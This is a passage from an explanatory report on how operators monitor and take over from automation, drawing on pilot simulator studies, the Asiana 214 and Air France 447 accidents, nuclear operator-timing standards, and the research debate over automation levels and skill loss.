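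Sarter and Woods gave 20 airline pilots an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had considerable experience with the aircraft, and the other six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse in unusual situations.

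Before each flight, the researchers asked the pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward again if the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. Of the four who included it, one thought it was only standard procedure and did not know what would happen if they skipped it.

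Another question was how to leave the automatic approach mode if a controller ordered a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it and three knew two, but seven knew none, and the other seven mixed methods that would work with others that would not. The pilots had the authority to override the automation, but many would have wasted time pressing a button that had no effect.

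The researchers also cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main attitude display was that some symbols vanished. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display. Sarter and Woods concluded that making something disappear is a poor way to signal a fault.

Some of these results come from what pilots said they would do, and a pilot who forgets a step in an interview might remember it when the levers start to move. Two pilots argued that they could hold the levers back. All 20 were volunteers, and they flew with an instructor who played a mostly passive co-pilot. In normal service, a second pilot might catch the error. But the pilots who missed the lost glideslope were flying the simulator at the time, so their difficulty was not only in answering questions.

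### Where pilots look

In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used eye-tracking to find out whether pilots miss a wrong mode because they do not look at it or because they do not understand it. Mumaw's slides *What's it doing now?* (2000), which appear to cover the same experiment, describe the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. During the flight, the researchers changed clearances, planted false mode indications and removed the glideslope. Afterwards, they tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation.

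In one event, the researchers left the automation in a mode that would keep the aircraft at cruising altitude past the point where it was due to descend. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the display showing the wrong mode and done nothing about it. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not know why it had stayed level.

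The pilots generally watched speed, altitude and other basic flight data far more than the mode indications. This habit is reasonable because these values show what the aircraft is doing, but it works less well in a case like this one, where the altitude looks normal until the descent fails to begin.

A record of the nine pilots' eye movements would suggest that they had monitored the mode. Mumaw and Billman could not tell whether the pilots had overlooked the displayed mode or had read it without knowing what it implied. Either way, telling them to look more often would not have been enough. The sample was small and the researchers had set up the errors deliberately, so the results do not show how often airline pilots miss a wrong mode in normal service.

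### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 with 307 people on board was too high on its approach to San Francisco in clear weather. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, but the aircraft was below the altitude set on the panel, so the automation began to climb towards it. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, this put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control speed. Neither he, the instructor beside him, nor the third pilot in the cockpit noticed the change.

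At 500 feet, the aircraft had slowed to the correct approach speed of 137 knots, but the engines were still at idle and it kept slowing. The crew noticed at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. It struck a seawall, and three passengers died.

HOLD exists to give pilots more control. Roger Cox, who led the NTSB's work on flight operations in this investigation, explains that pilots of older Boeings had to disengage the autothrottle to change thrust temporarily, whereas Boeing designed the 777's autothrottle to give way when the pilot moves the levers. The pilot's override worked as designed, but he did not know that it had also left him responsible for the speed. In the HAVEit framework, this was a control deficit, because neither the pilot nor the autothrottle was controlling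 the speed.

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) attributes the flying pilot's mistake to a faulty understanding of how the autopilot and autothrottle interact. The crew could have corrected it by accident if both switches for the flight director, which displays guidance for the pilots, had been off at the same moment. The autothrottle would then have gone into its speed mode and held 137 knots. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning both switches off for a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. The instructor followed this practice only loosely, and the two switches were never off together. The aircraft's low-speed alert was poorly suited to an approach because Boeing had designed it to prevent stalls in cruise.

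GBH's *NTSB* (2014) reports that Asiana argued the autothrottle should have kept the aircraft at a safe speed even after the pilot put it in HOLD. The NTSB put the crew's handling of the descent and inadequate monitoring first among the causes, but it listed the complexity of the automation, and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it, as contributing factors. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) notes that 777s had flown with automatic throttles for 18 years. That record does not show that pilots understood HOLD, because HOLD causes trouble only if nobody is watching the speed.

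The crew had the information they needed, because the airspeed display was correct. A pilot who saw the speed dropping had only to push the levers forward, whatever he thought the mode was. The NTSB blamed expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation for the crew's failure to do so in time. A pilot who believes the autothrottle is holding the speed has less reason to check it, so being wrong about the mode made the pilot less likely to discover the error.

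### XL Airways flight 888T

The A320 discussed earlier, which crashed near Perpignan in November 2008, was on a check flight before XL Airways Germany returned it to Air New Zealand. AIN's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010) summarises the French investigation. Technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting its angle-of-attack sensors, and water got into two of them and froze at altitude. The pilots were improvising the checks, and the investigators concluded that the extra workload kept them from noticing that the sensors had jammed.

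*A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, an entry on an aviation-safety reference site, describes a crew who wanted to confirm that the stall protection would activate as the aircraft slowed down. It did not activate at the expected speed, and they kept slowing until the aircraft stalled. As with the vanishing glideslope symbols in Sarter and Woods's simulator, the crew had to notice that something had not happened. They also had to infer that the protection had failed, rather than that the aircraft had not yet reached the limit.

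The automatic trim had meanwhile been raising the nose to hold altitude as the speed fell, and had moved the stabiliser almost as far as it would go. The pilots could not feel this change through the sidestick. When the captain applied full thrust to recover, the engines, which hang below the wings, pushed the nose up further. The flight-control computers then switched to direct law, in which the automatic trim stops working. The display showed a message to use manual trim, but neither pilot moved the trim wheel. Pushing the stick fully forward could not overcome the thrust and the stabiliser together, and the aircraft pitched up steeply and stalled again.

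## Whether there is enough time

Because the reactor at Davis-Besse was at low power, the shift supervisor had time to work out that a relief valve had stuck open. At full power, a diagnosis made just as quickly might have come too late.

### Time available and time required

The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, published in 2007, defines the time available as the period from the cue for an action to the moment when harm follows if nobody acts. The clock starts at the cue, which may come some time after the fault. The time required includes detecting the cue, diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do. It also includes fetching equipment, travelling to the right place, acting, and checking that the action has worked. The difference is the margin:

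margin = time available − time required

Suppose a crew has 30 minutes from an alarm to open a valve in another building. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A typical crew takes 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 8 to diagnose the problem and decide, 6 to get to the valve, and 5 to open it and see the flow rise:

2 + 8 + 6 + 5 = 21 minutes

That leaves a margin of 9 minutes, but only for the median crew, and half of all crews are slower. A crew can also lose more time than it can save, because a wrong diagnosis may cost 20 minutes and no amount of skill will save that many. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this lopsided shape. If the total time has a median of 21 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.4, the chance of being late is

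1 − Φ(ln(30/21) / 0.4) = 1 − Φ(0.89) ≈ 0.19

where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given value. About one crew in five is late, even though the typical crew has 9 minutes to spare. To get that down to one in twenty, the plant would have to provide about 41 minutes.

### The American standard

Designers have to decide which protective actions they can leave to operators. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), the first edition of ANSI/ANS-58.8, set time tests that a design had to pass before its safety analysis could rely on an operator instead of automatic protection.

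The draft standard ANSI-N660 gives an idea of how designers tested whether operators had enough time to act. The designer started with the time between a fault and the breach of a design limit, then subtracted the delay before the first alarm and the time the equipment needed to take effect. The designer also had to set aside a period in which no operator action counted, which was 5 minutes for moderately frequent faults, 10 for infrequent ones and 20 for the most severe. This gave operators time to get over the surprise, check the automatic systems and plan a response. After that, the designer had to allow at least 45 seconds for each switch or valve the operators had to use.

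Take an invented fault that reaches the limit after 20 minutes. The alarm comes after 1 minute, the pumps need 2 minutes to take effect, and the operators have four switches to operate, which takes 3 minutes. If the fault is in the infrequent category, the total is

1 + 10 + 3 + 2 = 16 minutes

and the designer may leave the action to the operators. In the most severe category the total is 26 minutes, so the designer has to automate it.

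Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, compared these allowances with what crews did. They put 24 teams from three utilities through ten faults in a simulator of a boiling-water reactor, a type in which the water boils in the reactor itself. The simulator's computer recorded when anyone on the team took the first corrective action. These are six of the ten faults:

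| Fault | Draft allowance | Median first action | 95 percent of teams within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine trip | 5 min | 17 s | 54 s |
| Condenser tube leak | 5 min | 75 s | 322 s |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | 5 min | 185 s | 387 s |
| Loss of off-site power | 10 min | 12 s | 55 s |
| Steam relief valve failure | 10 min | 89 s | 350 s |
| Fuel element damage | 20 min | 7 s | 22 s |

The teams' speed depended little on the fault's severity. They acted fastest when an alarm was specific and the response was simple. After the relief valve failure, someone had to leave the main panel and read a temperature recorder on a back panel to find out which valve was open. After the condenser leak, the teams had to check several instruments to identify the affected condenser. Loss of vacuum began with a slow fall in the generator's output, and because timing started at the fault, some of the 387 seconds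 passed before anyone noticed a problem.

The results gave little support for using a fault's severity to predict how long a diagnosis takes. The longer allowances for severe faults may still be justified, because the study included only one fault from the most severe category and a simulated accident does not frighten people as a real one might.

The response times fitted a lognormal distribution well. The published percentiles imply log standard deviations from about 0.45, for loss of vacuum, to about 1.3, for a loss of shutdown cooling, so the 0.4 in the valve example is a little optimistic. The share of crews who would be late in that example is 21 percent with a value of 0.45 and 39 percent with 1.3. The 39 percent is probably too pessimistic for a 21-minute job, because delays in a long series of steps partly average out.

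The standard has since changed in scope. In the early 1990s, its working group checked the time tests against newer industry data, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. The American Nuclear Society's 1994 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, has separate intervals for diagnosis and operator action. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec quotes that edition's warning that the intervals are minimum values for plant design and should not be used to set action times in procedures or training.

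The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed October 2024), drops the word "design" from its title. It covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements for manual actions with a deadline. Tracking matters because a plant can replace its controls or rewrite its procedures long after it was designed.

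### The 30-minute rule

Some regulators use a 30-minute rule, under which a plant's automatic protection should cope without operators for the first half hour after a fault. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide *Early initiation of safety systems* treats 30 minutes as a design assumption. It also covers deviations from that assumption and operator action within the period, so the rule does not absolutely prohibit relying on people sooner.

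American nuclear plants have relied on operators to act much faster. An industry white paper, which the NRC (2008) published with its staff's comments, lists actions that operators were expected to take in under 15 minutes under existing licences. These actions include tripping the reactor coolant pumps when the water gets too close to boiling, starting emergency feedwater after certain pipe breaks, and tripping the reactor by hand in some cases when the automatic trip fails.

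The staff asked what event the white paper measured these times from. Fifteen minutes from the start of the fault gives an operator less time to respond than 15 minutes from the first alarm. The staff also asked whether one of the figures was the minimum time that had to be available or the maximum an operator could take.

The white paper dealt mainly with a fault that disables several channels of a digital protection system at once, leaving operators to start the safety equipment. It argued that diagnosis would take very little time because two separate alarms would send the crew straight to the emergency procedures. The staff replied that such a failure during an accident would set off a cascade of alarms and slow the crew down. The large number of alarms during the Three Mile Island accident supports the staff's view.

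The two sides' time estimates could also differ by minutes depending on what each counted as one action. The version of ANSI/ANS-58.8 in force at the time allowed at least one minute for each "discrete manipulation". The white paper proposed counting two valves and a pump as a single manipulation if their controls were on the same touch screen, and as three if the operator had to move between screens. The estimated time for the same equipment would be one minute in the first case and three in the second.

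### Feasible and reliable actions

In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged the cables of both safety equipment and its backups. The NRC then required existing plants to separate such cables, for example with a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours. In the early 1990s, it turned out that a widely used barrier material, Thermo-Lag, did not withstand fire for as long as it should. Instead of upgrading it, some plants planned, without the NRC's approval, to send operators out to work valves and switches by hand.

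The NRC told the industry in 2002 that this broke the rules. It began writing a rule to allow such actions under set conditions, but dropped it after concluding that it would not prevent many exemption requests. In 2007 the NRC published the conditions as guidance for judging those requests.

Under this guidance, a manual action has to be both feasible and reliable. It is feasible if operators can do it within the time available, and one success in three attempts is enough. The plant demonstrates this by timing at least one randomly chosen crew as it carries out the action. The action is reliable if different crews can do it dependably under varying conditions.

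In the valve example, a single crew has an 81 percent chance of passing such a test. The plant could easily conclude that the action works, although one crew in five would be late. If the plant had six crews and tested them all, the chance that every one finished in time would be only

0.81⁶ ≈ 0.28

A demonstration also leaves out much of what happens in a fire. The operator may be at the far end of the plant when the alarm sounds, and may then find a locked door, a stiff handwheel or a broken radio. Smoke, fire hoses, water on the floor and breathing apparatus can slow people down, and some people wear the apparatus more comfortably than others. If the reactor is running during the demonstration, the crew may only be able to simulate turning the valve.

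The guidance therefore calls for extra time. A 2004 expert panel suggested allowing twice the demonstrated time. Allowing 42 minutes for the 21-minute job would reduce the share of late crews from 19 percent to about 4 percent. The NRC describes the panel's reasoning as an illustration and does not require the factor of two. Analysts can instead add time for each likely delay or show that their estimate was already cautious enough.

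A plant can also shorten the job by placing an operator near the valve in advance, which would save the 6 minutes of travel and cut the median to 15 minutes. Thirty minutes would then be twice the time required, and about 4 percent of crews would again be late, assuming the same spread. But that operator could not also serve on the fire brigade during that shift, because both jobs would need doing at once.

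The time available is also uncertain, because a fast fire may destroy a cable almost immediately, while a slow one may leave it working for some time. Analysts can model the fire, or assume that it disables everything in the area at once and that the detectors respond late. If the crew misses a deadline based on these assumptions, the plant may still argue that the real deadline would be later, but it must justify the difference.

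For manual actions that back up a digital protection system, the NRC (2016) expects a stricter test. The plant estimates the time required, then times all its crews on a full simulator. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus a margin must be less than the time available. One acceptable margin is the longest time it would take to recover from any single plausible error. If recovering from going to the wrong valve takes 10 minutes, the valve example fails, because 21 minutes plus the 10-minute margin is 31 minutes, which is too long for the time available.

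NRC staff look more closely when the margin, the time available minus the time the job takes, is below 30 minutes. A job that takes 21 minutes would attract closer review even with 50 minutes available, because the margin is only 29 minutes. The threshold does not govern how soon after the fault operators may act. The NRC also cautions that the older ANSI/ANS-58.8 intervals came from tests on analog controls and may not suit digital ones.

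### Why aviation works in seconds

When regulators certify an airliner, they assume that pilots recognise and react to many failures within seconds. Boeing followed this practice when it assumed that pilots would immediately counter an unwanted MCAS command.

Pilots can react faster than most plant operators partly because they sit at the controls. In the valve example, travel takes 6 of the 21 minutes. The failures certifiers consider also tend to call for one practised response, such as disconnecting the autopilot and levelling the aircraft. Pilots can often feel the aircraft move, too.

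The bigger difference between reactors and airliners is how long each can safely go without operator action. A trip stops a reactor's chain reaction, and the water in the system and the automatic pumps can then carry away the heat while the crew decides what to do. An airliner in flight has no comparable safe state. Qantas flight 72 dropped about 150 feet in the two seconds when the captain's stick had no effect. If a regulator did not let designers count on pilot action in the first 30 minutes after a failure, an aircraft would have to survive every failure for that long without its pilots' help.

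Nuclear designers can start with how long operators need to respond and automate any action that has to happen sooner. In aviation, the aircraft's motion often determines how much time is available, so designers have to make a failure mild enough for pilots to correct within seconds, make it very unlikely, or automate the response.

Assuming that pilots respond within a few seconds is reasonable for one obvious failure, but doubtful when they have to work out what is wrong. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 moved the cutout switches roughly 40 seconds after MCAS first activated. On Lufthansa flight 1829, the co-pilot pulled back on the stick for about 45 seconds before he told the captain that something was wrong. Even in Beare's reactor simulator, where the teams expected trouble, the median response to the clearest alarms was between 7 and 17 seconds. Reactor operators usually have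 less reason to hurry than pilots, so the comparison is rough.

### Touching the controls and regaining control

The largest body of experiments on takeover times comes from research on automated driving, mostly in simulators. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself while the driver watches the road, reads or uses a phone. An alarm then tells the driver to take over, perhaps because a broken-down car is blocking the lane. Researchers measure how long the driver takes to touch the wheel, or to deliberately steer or brake. They can also measure how well the driver controls the car afterwards, for example by how far it strays from its lane.

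The two kinds of measurement can differ widely. Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h, or about 33 metres per second. The driver takes hold of the wheel 2 seconds after the alarm but needs 12 seconds to understand the traffic and steer steadily. The car covers about 67 metres before the driver takes the wheel and 400 before the driver has it properly under control. An engineer who took 2 seconds as the time required would set the alarm to sound 333 metres too late.

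Takeover time depends partly on what the driver was doing beforehand. Someone holding a phone has to put it down, and someone looking at a screen has to find out what is on the road. People also tend to act sooner when a hazard is close, so a short takeover time may mean that the experimenters gave little warning. A hurried driver may also steer too hard.

In HAVEit's cars, a hand on the wheel counted as a sign that the driver had taken over, but it is weak evidence that the driver knows what is in the next lane.

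Beare and colleagues recorded a similar difference among reactor crews. In one exercise, a faulty controller sent too much water to the reactor. The median time to the first action was 12 seconds. One team switched the controller to manual after 4 seconds and didn't need to do anything else. Eight teams did not control the water level in time, and the reactor tripped. One of these eight had a recorded response time of 23 seconds, but its first action was in response to the trip rather than the faulty controller. Across eight of the ten faults, the teams left out 33 of the 614 control actions that their procedures specifically required, although some of the omissions were minor.

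Simulators probably make people look faster than they would be in normal service. In the same feedwater exercise, eight teams acted before the alarm sounded. The researchers attributed this to operators in a simulator expecting something to happen at any minute. Each time recorded was also that of whichever of three or four team members acted first, so an operator working alone would probably be slower. A volunteer in a driving experiment likewise expects something to happen within the session, whereas the owner of an automated car might go for months without an urgent alarm.

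Comparisons between response times in a simulator are likely to transfer to real control rooms better than the times themselves. If teams in a simulator take several times as long to act on a vague alarm as on a specific one, they will probably be slower to act on the vague alarm in a real control room too, even if both times are longer there. Most volunteers in driving experiments still drive themselves regularly, whereas an operator who has hardly used the manual controls for years may have lost some of the skill.

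## Whether the operator can still do the task

In 1983, when many plants still employed operators who had once run them by hand, Bainbridge asked how automation would affect their skills. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far, and keeps the process swinging around the target. Experienced operators have a sense of how much to adjust and when, but they lose it if they don't use it. After years of only monitoring the process on a screen, they may control it no better than a beginner would.

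### Bainbridge's ironies

Suppose each turn of a valve raises the level in a tank by 5 cm, after a delay, and the level is 10 cm too low. (The numbers are invented.) A practised operator gives the valve two turns and waits. An operator who remembers a turn as worth only 2 cm gives it five, and the level ends up 15 cm too high. As long as the operator relies on the wrong figure, each correction multiplies the error by

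1 − 5/2 = −1.5

so the level is next 22.5 cm too low. A smaller misjudgement does little harm. If the operator thinks a turn is worth 4 cm, each correction multiplies the error by 1 − 5/4 = −0.25, and the swings soon die out.

Most people would notice the overshoot and revise their estimate. But operators usually take over because something is wrong with the process, so they also have to work out whether the fault or their own adjustment caused the overshoot. Bainbridge concluded that an operator who takes over needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

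Diagnosing the fault takes knowledge of how the plant behaves. People build up this knowledge by trying things and seeing the results, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. In manually controlled plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to take over from the automation in a hurry has no time to do so.

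Bainbridge did not think monitoring could make up for this. People can't keep watch for long when little happens, so an alarm has to do it, and then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. She also called it an "impossible task" for an operator to check, in real time, a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable, and has no firm basis for overruling it.

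Bainbridge's advice depended on how fast the process can go wrong. If the process can safely run for several minutes without intervention, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. With less time, operators can rely on responses they have practised repeatedly in a realistic simulator. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, as they can in a pressurised-water reactor, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said the plant should not be built. She also noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at stepping in.

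### Taking over after a failure

Bainbridge's paper was mainly an argument, but some experiments already supported it. In a later tribute to Bainbridge, Barry Strauch, formerly of the NTSB, cites a study by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected faults better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automated one. Researchers call operators "out of the loop" when they have lost track of a process because automation has been controlling it.

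In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment on how people's ability to take over a task depends on what the automation leaves them to do. Participants solved car-navigation problems at five levels of automation, from deciding alone to leaving the whole decision to an expert system. When the system failed, people who had been using full automation took longer to decide than people who had been deciding for themselves. They still knew the facts of the problem but had a poorer understanding of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to passive processing, since these participants had seen the information without having to use it.

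The experiment was too short for anyone to lose a long-practised skill, so the result supports Bainbridge's point about knowing the current state of the process, but not her point about fading skill.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They counted a system as more automated if it took over later stages of the task, such as choosing an action, or did more of the work within a stage. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

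For example, five levels of automation form ten pairs. Suppose people recover best from a failure after working manually and worst after full automation, with no significant difference among the three levels in between. In seven pairs the more automated system does worse, and the other three pairs are ties, so

tau = −7 / √(10 × 7) ≈ −0.84

This is the value that the meta-analysis gives for Endsley and Kiris's experiment. The averages across experiments were:

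| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |

Wickens and his colleagues call the pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The evidence that automation helps in routine work is much stronger than the evidence that it hurts after a failure. The test for the second effect was one-sided, so it could detect only the predicted loss. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The method also treated every non-significant difference as a tie, which could hide real effects in small experiments.

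The trade-off looked sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance. It was −0.90 for performance after a failure, but only two of the six measured this, so that figure is much less secure. Even so, a plausible explanation is that people who still have to choose an action must keep thinking about the process.

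### The skills that pilots keep

In a 2014 study of skill loss, Stephen Casner and three colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, using different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were a little rusty but mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Some struggled to track the aircraft's position without a map display, work out the next navigation step or recognise an instrument failure. These problems were related to how often the pilots' thoughts had wandered from the flight while the automation was on.

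Bainbridge expected both manual and cognitive skills to fade, and Casner's results suggest the cognitive ones are more at risk. Casner's study did not follow pilots over time, though, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost. It also can't show whether pilots who learn to fly in highly automated aircraft will keep a manual skill they practised less to begin with.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did compare performance before and after automation, using colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps. Without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The drop is consistent with a loss of skill within months, but the study was observational, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part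 of it.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to trained professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they note that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants other than students. Two tested military personnel on tasks outside their expertise or only partly within it, and the other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots. More automation improved routine performance only for the airline pilots, and none of the four experiments found a loss of awareness. But only the experiment on controllers measured performance after a failure, so there was little evidence either way on whether more automation makes professionals perform worse when it fails.

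Jamieson and Skraaning's own evidence comes from realistic control-room simulators. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four earlier experiments. In an exploratory experiment from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators supported the automation when systems failed. The researchers searched performance scores, videos, logs and interviews for moments when crews had fallen out of the loop. Experts examined 17 probable cases, but performance had not dropped as expected.

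An experiment from 1998 raised doubts about whether the degree of automation in a real plant can be measured. Experts had sorted six scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting by counting and timing the actions of controllers, protection systems and automatic programs, but they could justify almost any classification depending on the formula they used.

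The remaining experiments tested computerised procedures, software that guides operators through the steps of a task and may carry out some of them. In one, at the French utility EDF, increasing the automation of the procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance during failures. That experiment was probably very small. The reported statistics imply only six participants if each worked with all three degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the participants in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators.

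The other procedure experiment, from 2002, appears to be the one that Jamieson and Skraaning later published as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures manually or with one of three degrees of automated support. Neither the crews' ability to handle a failure nor their workload depended on the degree of automation. Their measured awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts.

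### The dispute over what counts as a failure

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns people who lose automation they have been relying on. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.) In the experiment, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close, but the automated procedures kept working. Working procedures may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and help more when more of the work is automated.

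They also criticised the measure of awareness, which asked operators which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators' own ratings did fit the model, showing more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight because performance had not changed.

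The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both sides of the trade-off. It was also small. By a standard calculation, comparing two degrees of automation across eight crews gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it is larger than about 1.1 standard deviations. A harmful effect could easily be smaller than that and still matter in practice.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion. They returned to the definition of failure in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which argues that overly narrow or broad definitions limit what the models can explain. One of their examples is Qantas flight 72, in which the computers followed their programming but acted on false data. An experiment in which an aid stops working would not reproduce that situation.

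The reply from Wickens and colleagues convincingly defends the lumberjack model, since the valve experiment did not take the automation away. The experiment is still useful to plant designers because crews have to deal with equipment faults as well as computer failures. It gives no sign that automated procedures make crews worse at handling broken valves, although a study of this size cannot rule that out.

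Researchers also disagree about a related question, whether levels of automation are useful to designers. David Kaber, a human-factors researcher, acknowledged that experiments on them had produced inconsistent results but wanted to refine the models rather than abandon them. He considered them handy and the best guidance the field could offer. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that models with poor predictive power are not handy, and that more detailed ones would need data nobody is likely to collect. They pointed to several airlines that had given up rigid definitions of levels because pilots can combine the autopilot, autothrottle and other features in many ways. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that changes to the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

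### Students and trained crews

Students in a laboratory typically learn a task in a few hours and then face failures that experimenters schedule at random, so they have little chance to learn when the automation is likely to go wrong. Experienced operators often know which conditions cause trouble, and they can put off less urgent work when they expect trouble. They also work in crews, so one person may notice what another has missed.

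The gap may also reflect how much nuclear operators practise. At one US plant, crews reportedly work four weeks on shift and train during the fifth. If more automation does not harm such crews, frequent practice may be preventing the harm that Bainbridge predicted. That result may not hold for operators who seldom train.

*Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) provides further evidence against a simple trade-off, using a realistic simulation of railway signalling. Participants reported less workload with more automation, both in normal running and during disruptions. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. But a disrupted timetable is not a failure of the automation, so the objection to the valve experiment applies here too.

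None of these simulator experiments followed the same operators through years of reduced practice. They can show how well people recover when automation has been doing the work for a while, but not how much skill operators lose over a career of monitoring.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left for his rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Eight minutes after he left, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed, and the speed readings became unreliable. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight-control computers switched to alternate law, which has no hard limit to prevent a stall.

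The engines and control surfaces were working, and the probes recovered within about a minute. Holding roughly the same pitch and thrust would have kept the aircraft safe. Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled back on the sidestick, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, losing speed. About 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous stall warning began. The co-pilot applied full thrust but kept the nose up, and the aircraft stalled.

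When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still raised and its angle of attack above 40 degrees. The co-pilot flying continued to pull back for most of the descent, and the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser far nose-up in response. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

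Poor handling skill helps explain the first minute, although the co-pilots may never have learned the skill rather than lost it. Airliners normally cruise on autopilot, and the BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained in manual handling or unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Lack of training cannot be the whole explanation, because other crews had coped in 13 earlier cases the BEA studied, in which A330s and similar A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. Many of those crews did not follow the official procedure either, but most stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude.

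Surprise plausibly explains the first hard pull and the crew's failure to start the unreliable-airspeed procedure. It explains the next three minutes less well, especially for the captain, who was not at the controls when the autopilot disconnected. He came back to extreme readings without having seen how they developed, and he did not identify the stall either. His position was close to that of Bainbridge's operator, who has to act before having time to build up a picture of the process.

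The warnings became most misleading after the aircraft had stalled. The first continuous warning lasted 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct input could set off the alarm and pulling back could silence it. The flight director's guidance bars also disappeared and reappeared, at times showing a nose-up command. The BEA thought they might have influenced the co-pilot.

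The confusing warnings are therefore a better explanation for the crew's failure to recover than for the stall itself. For the first minute, the stall warning was correct, and lowering the nose would have worked. By the time the captain returned, someone had to recognise the stall and then hold the nose down long enough to regain speed, even as the warning started again.

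## When overriding the automation makes things worse

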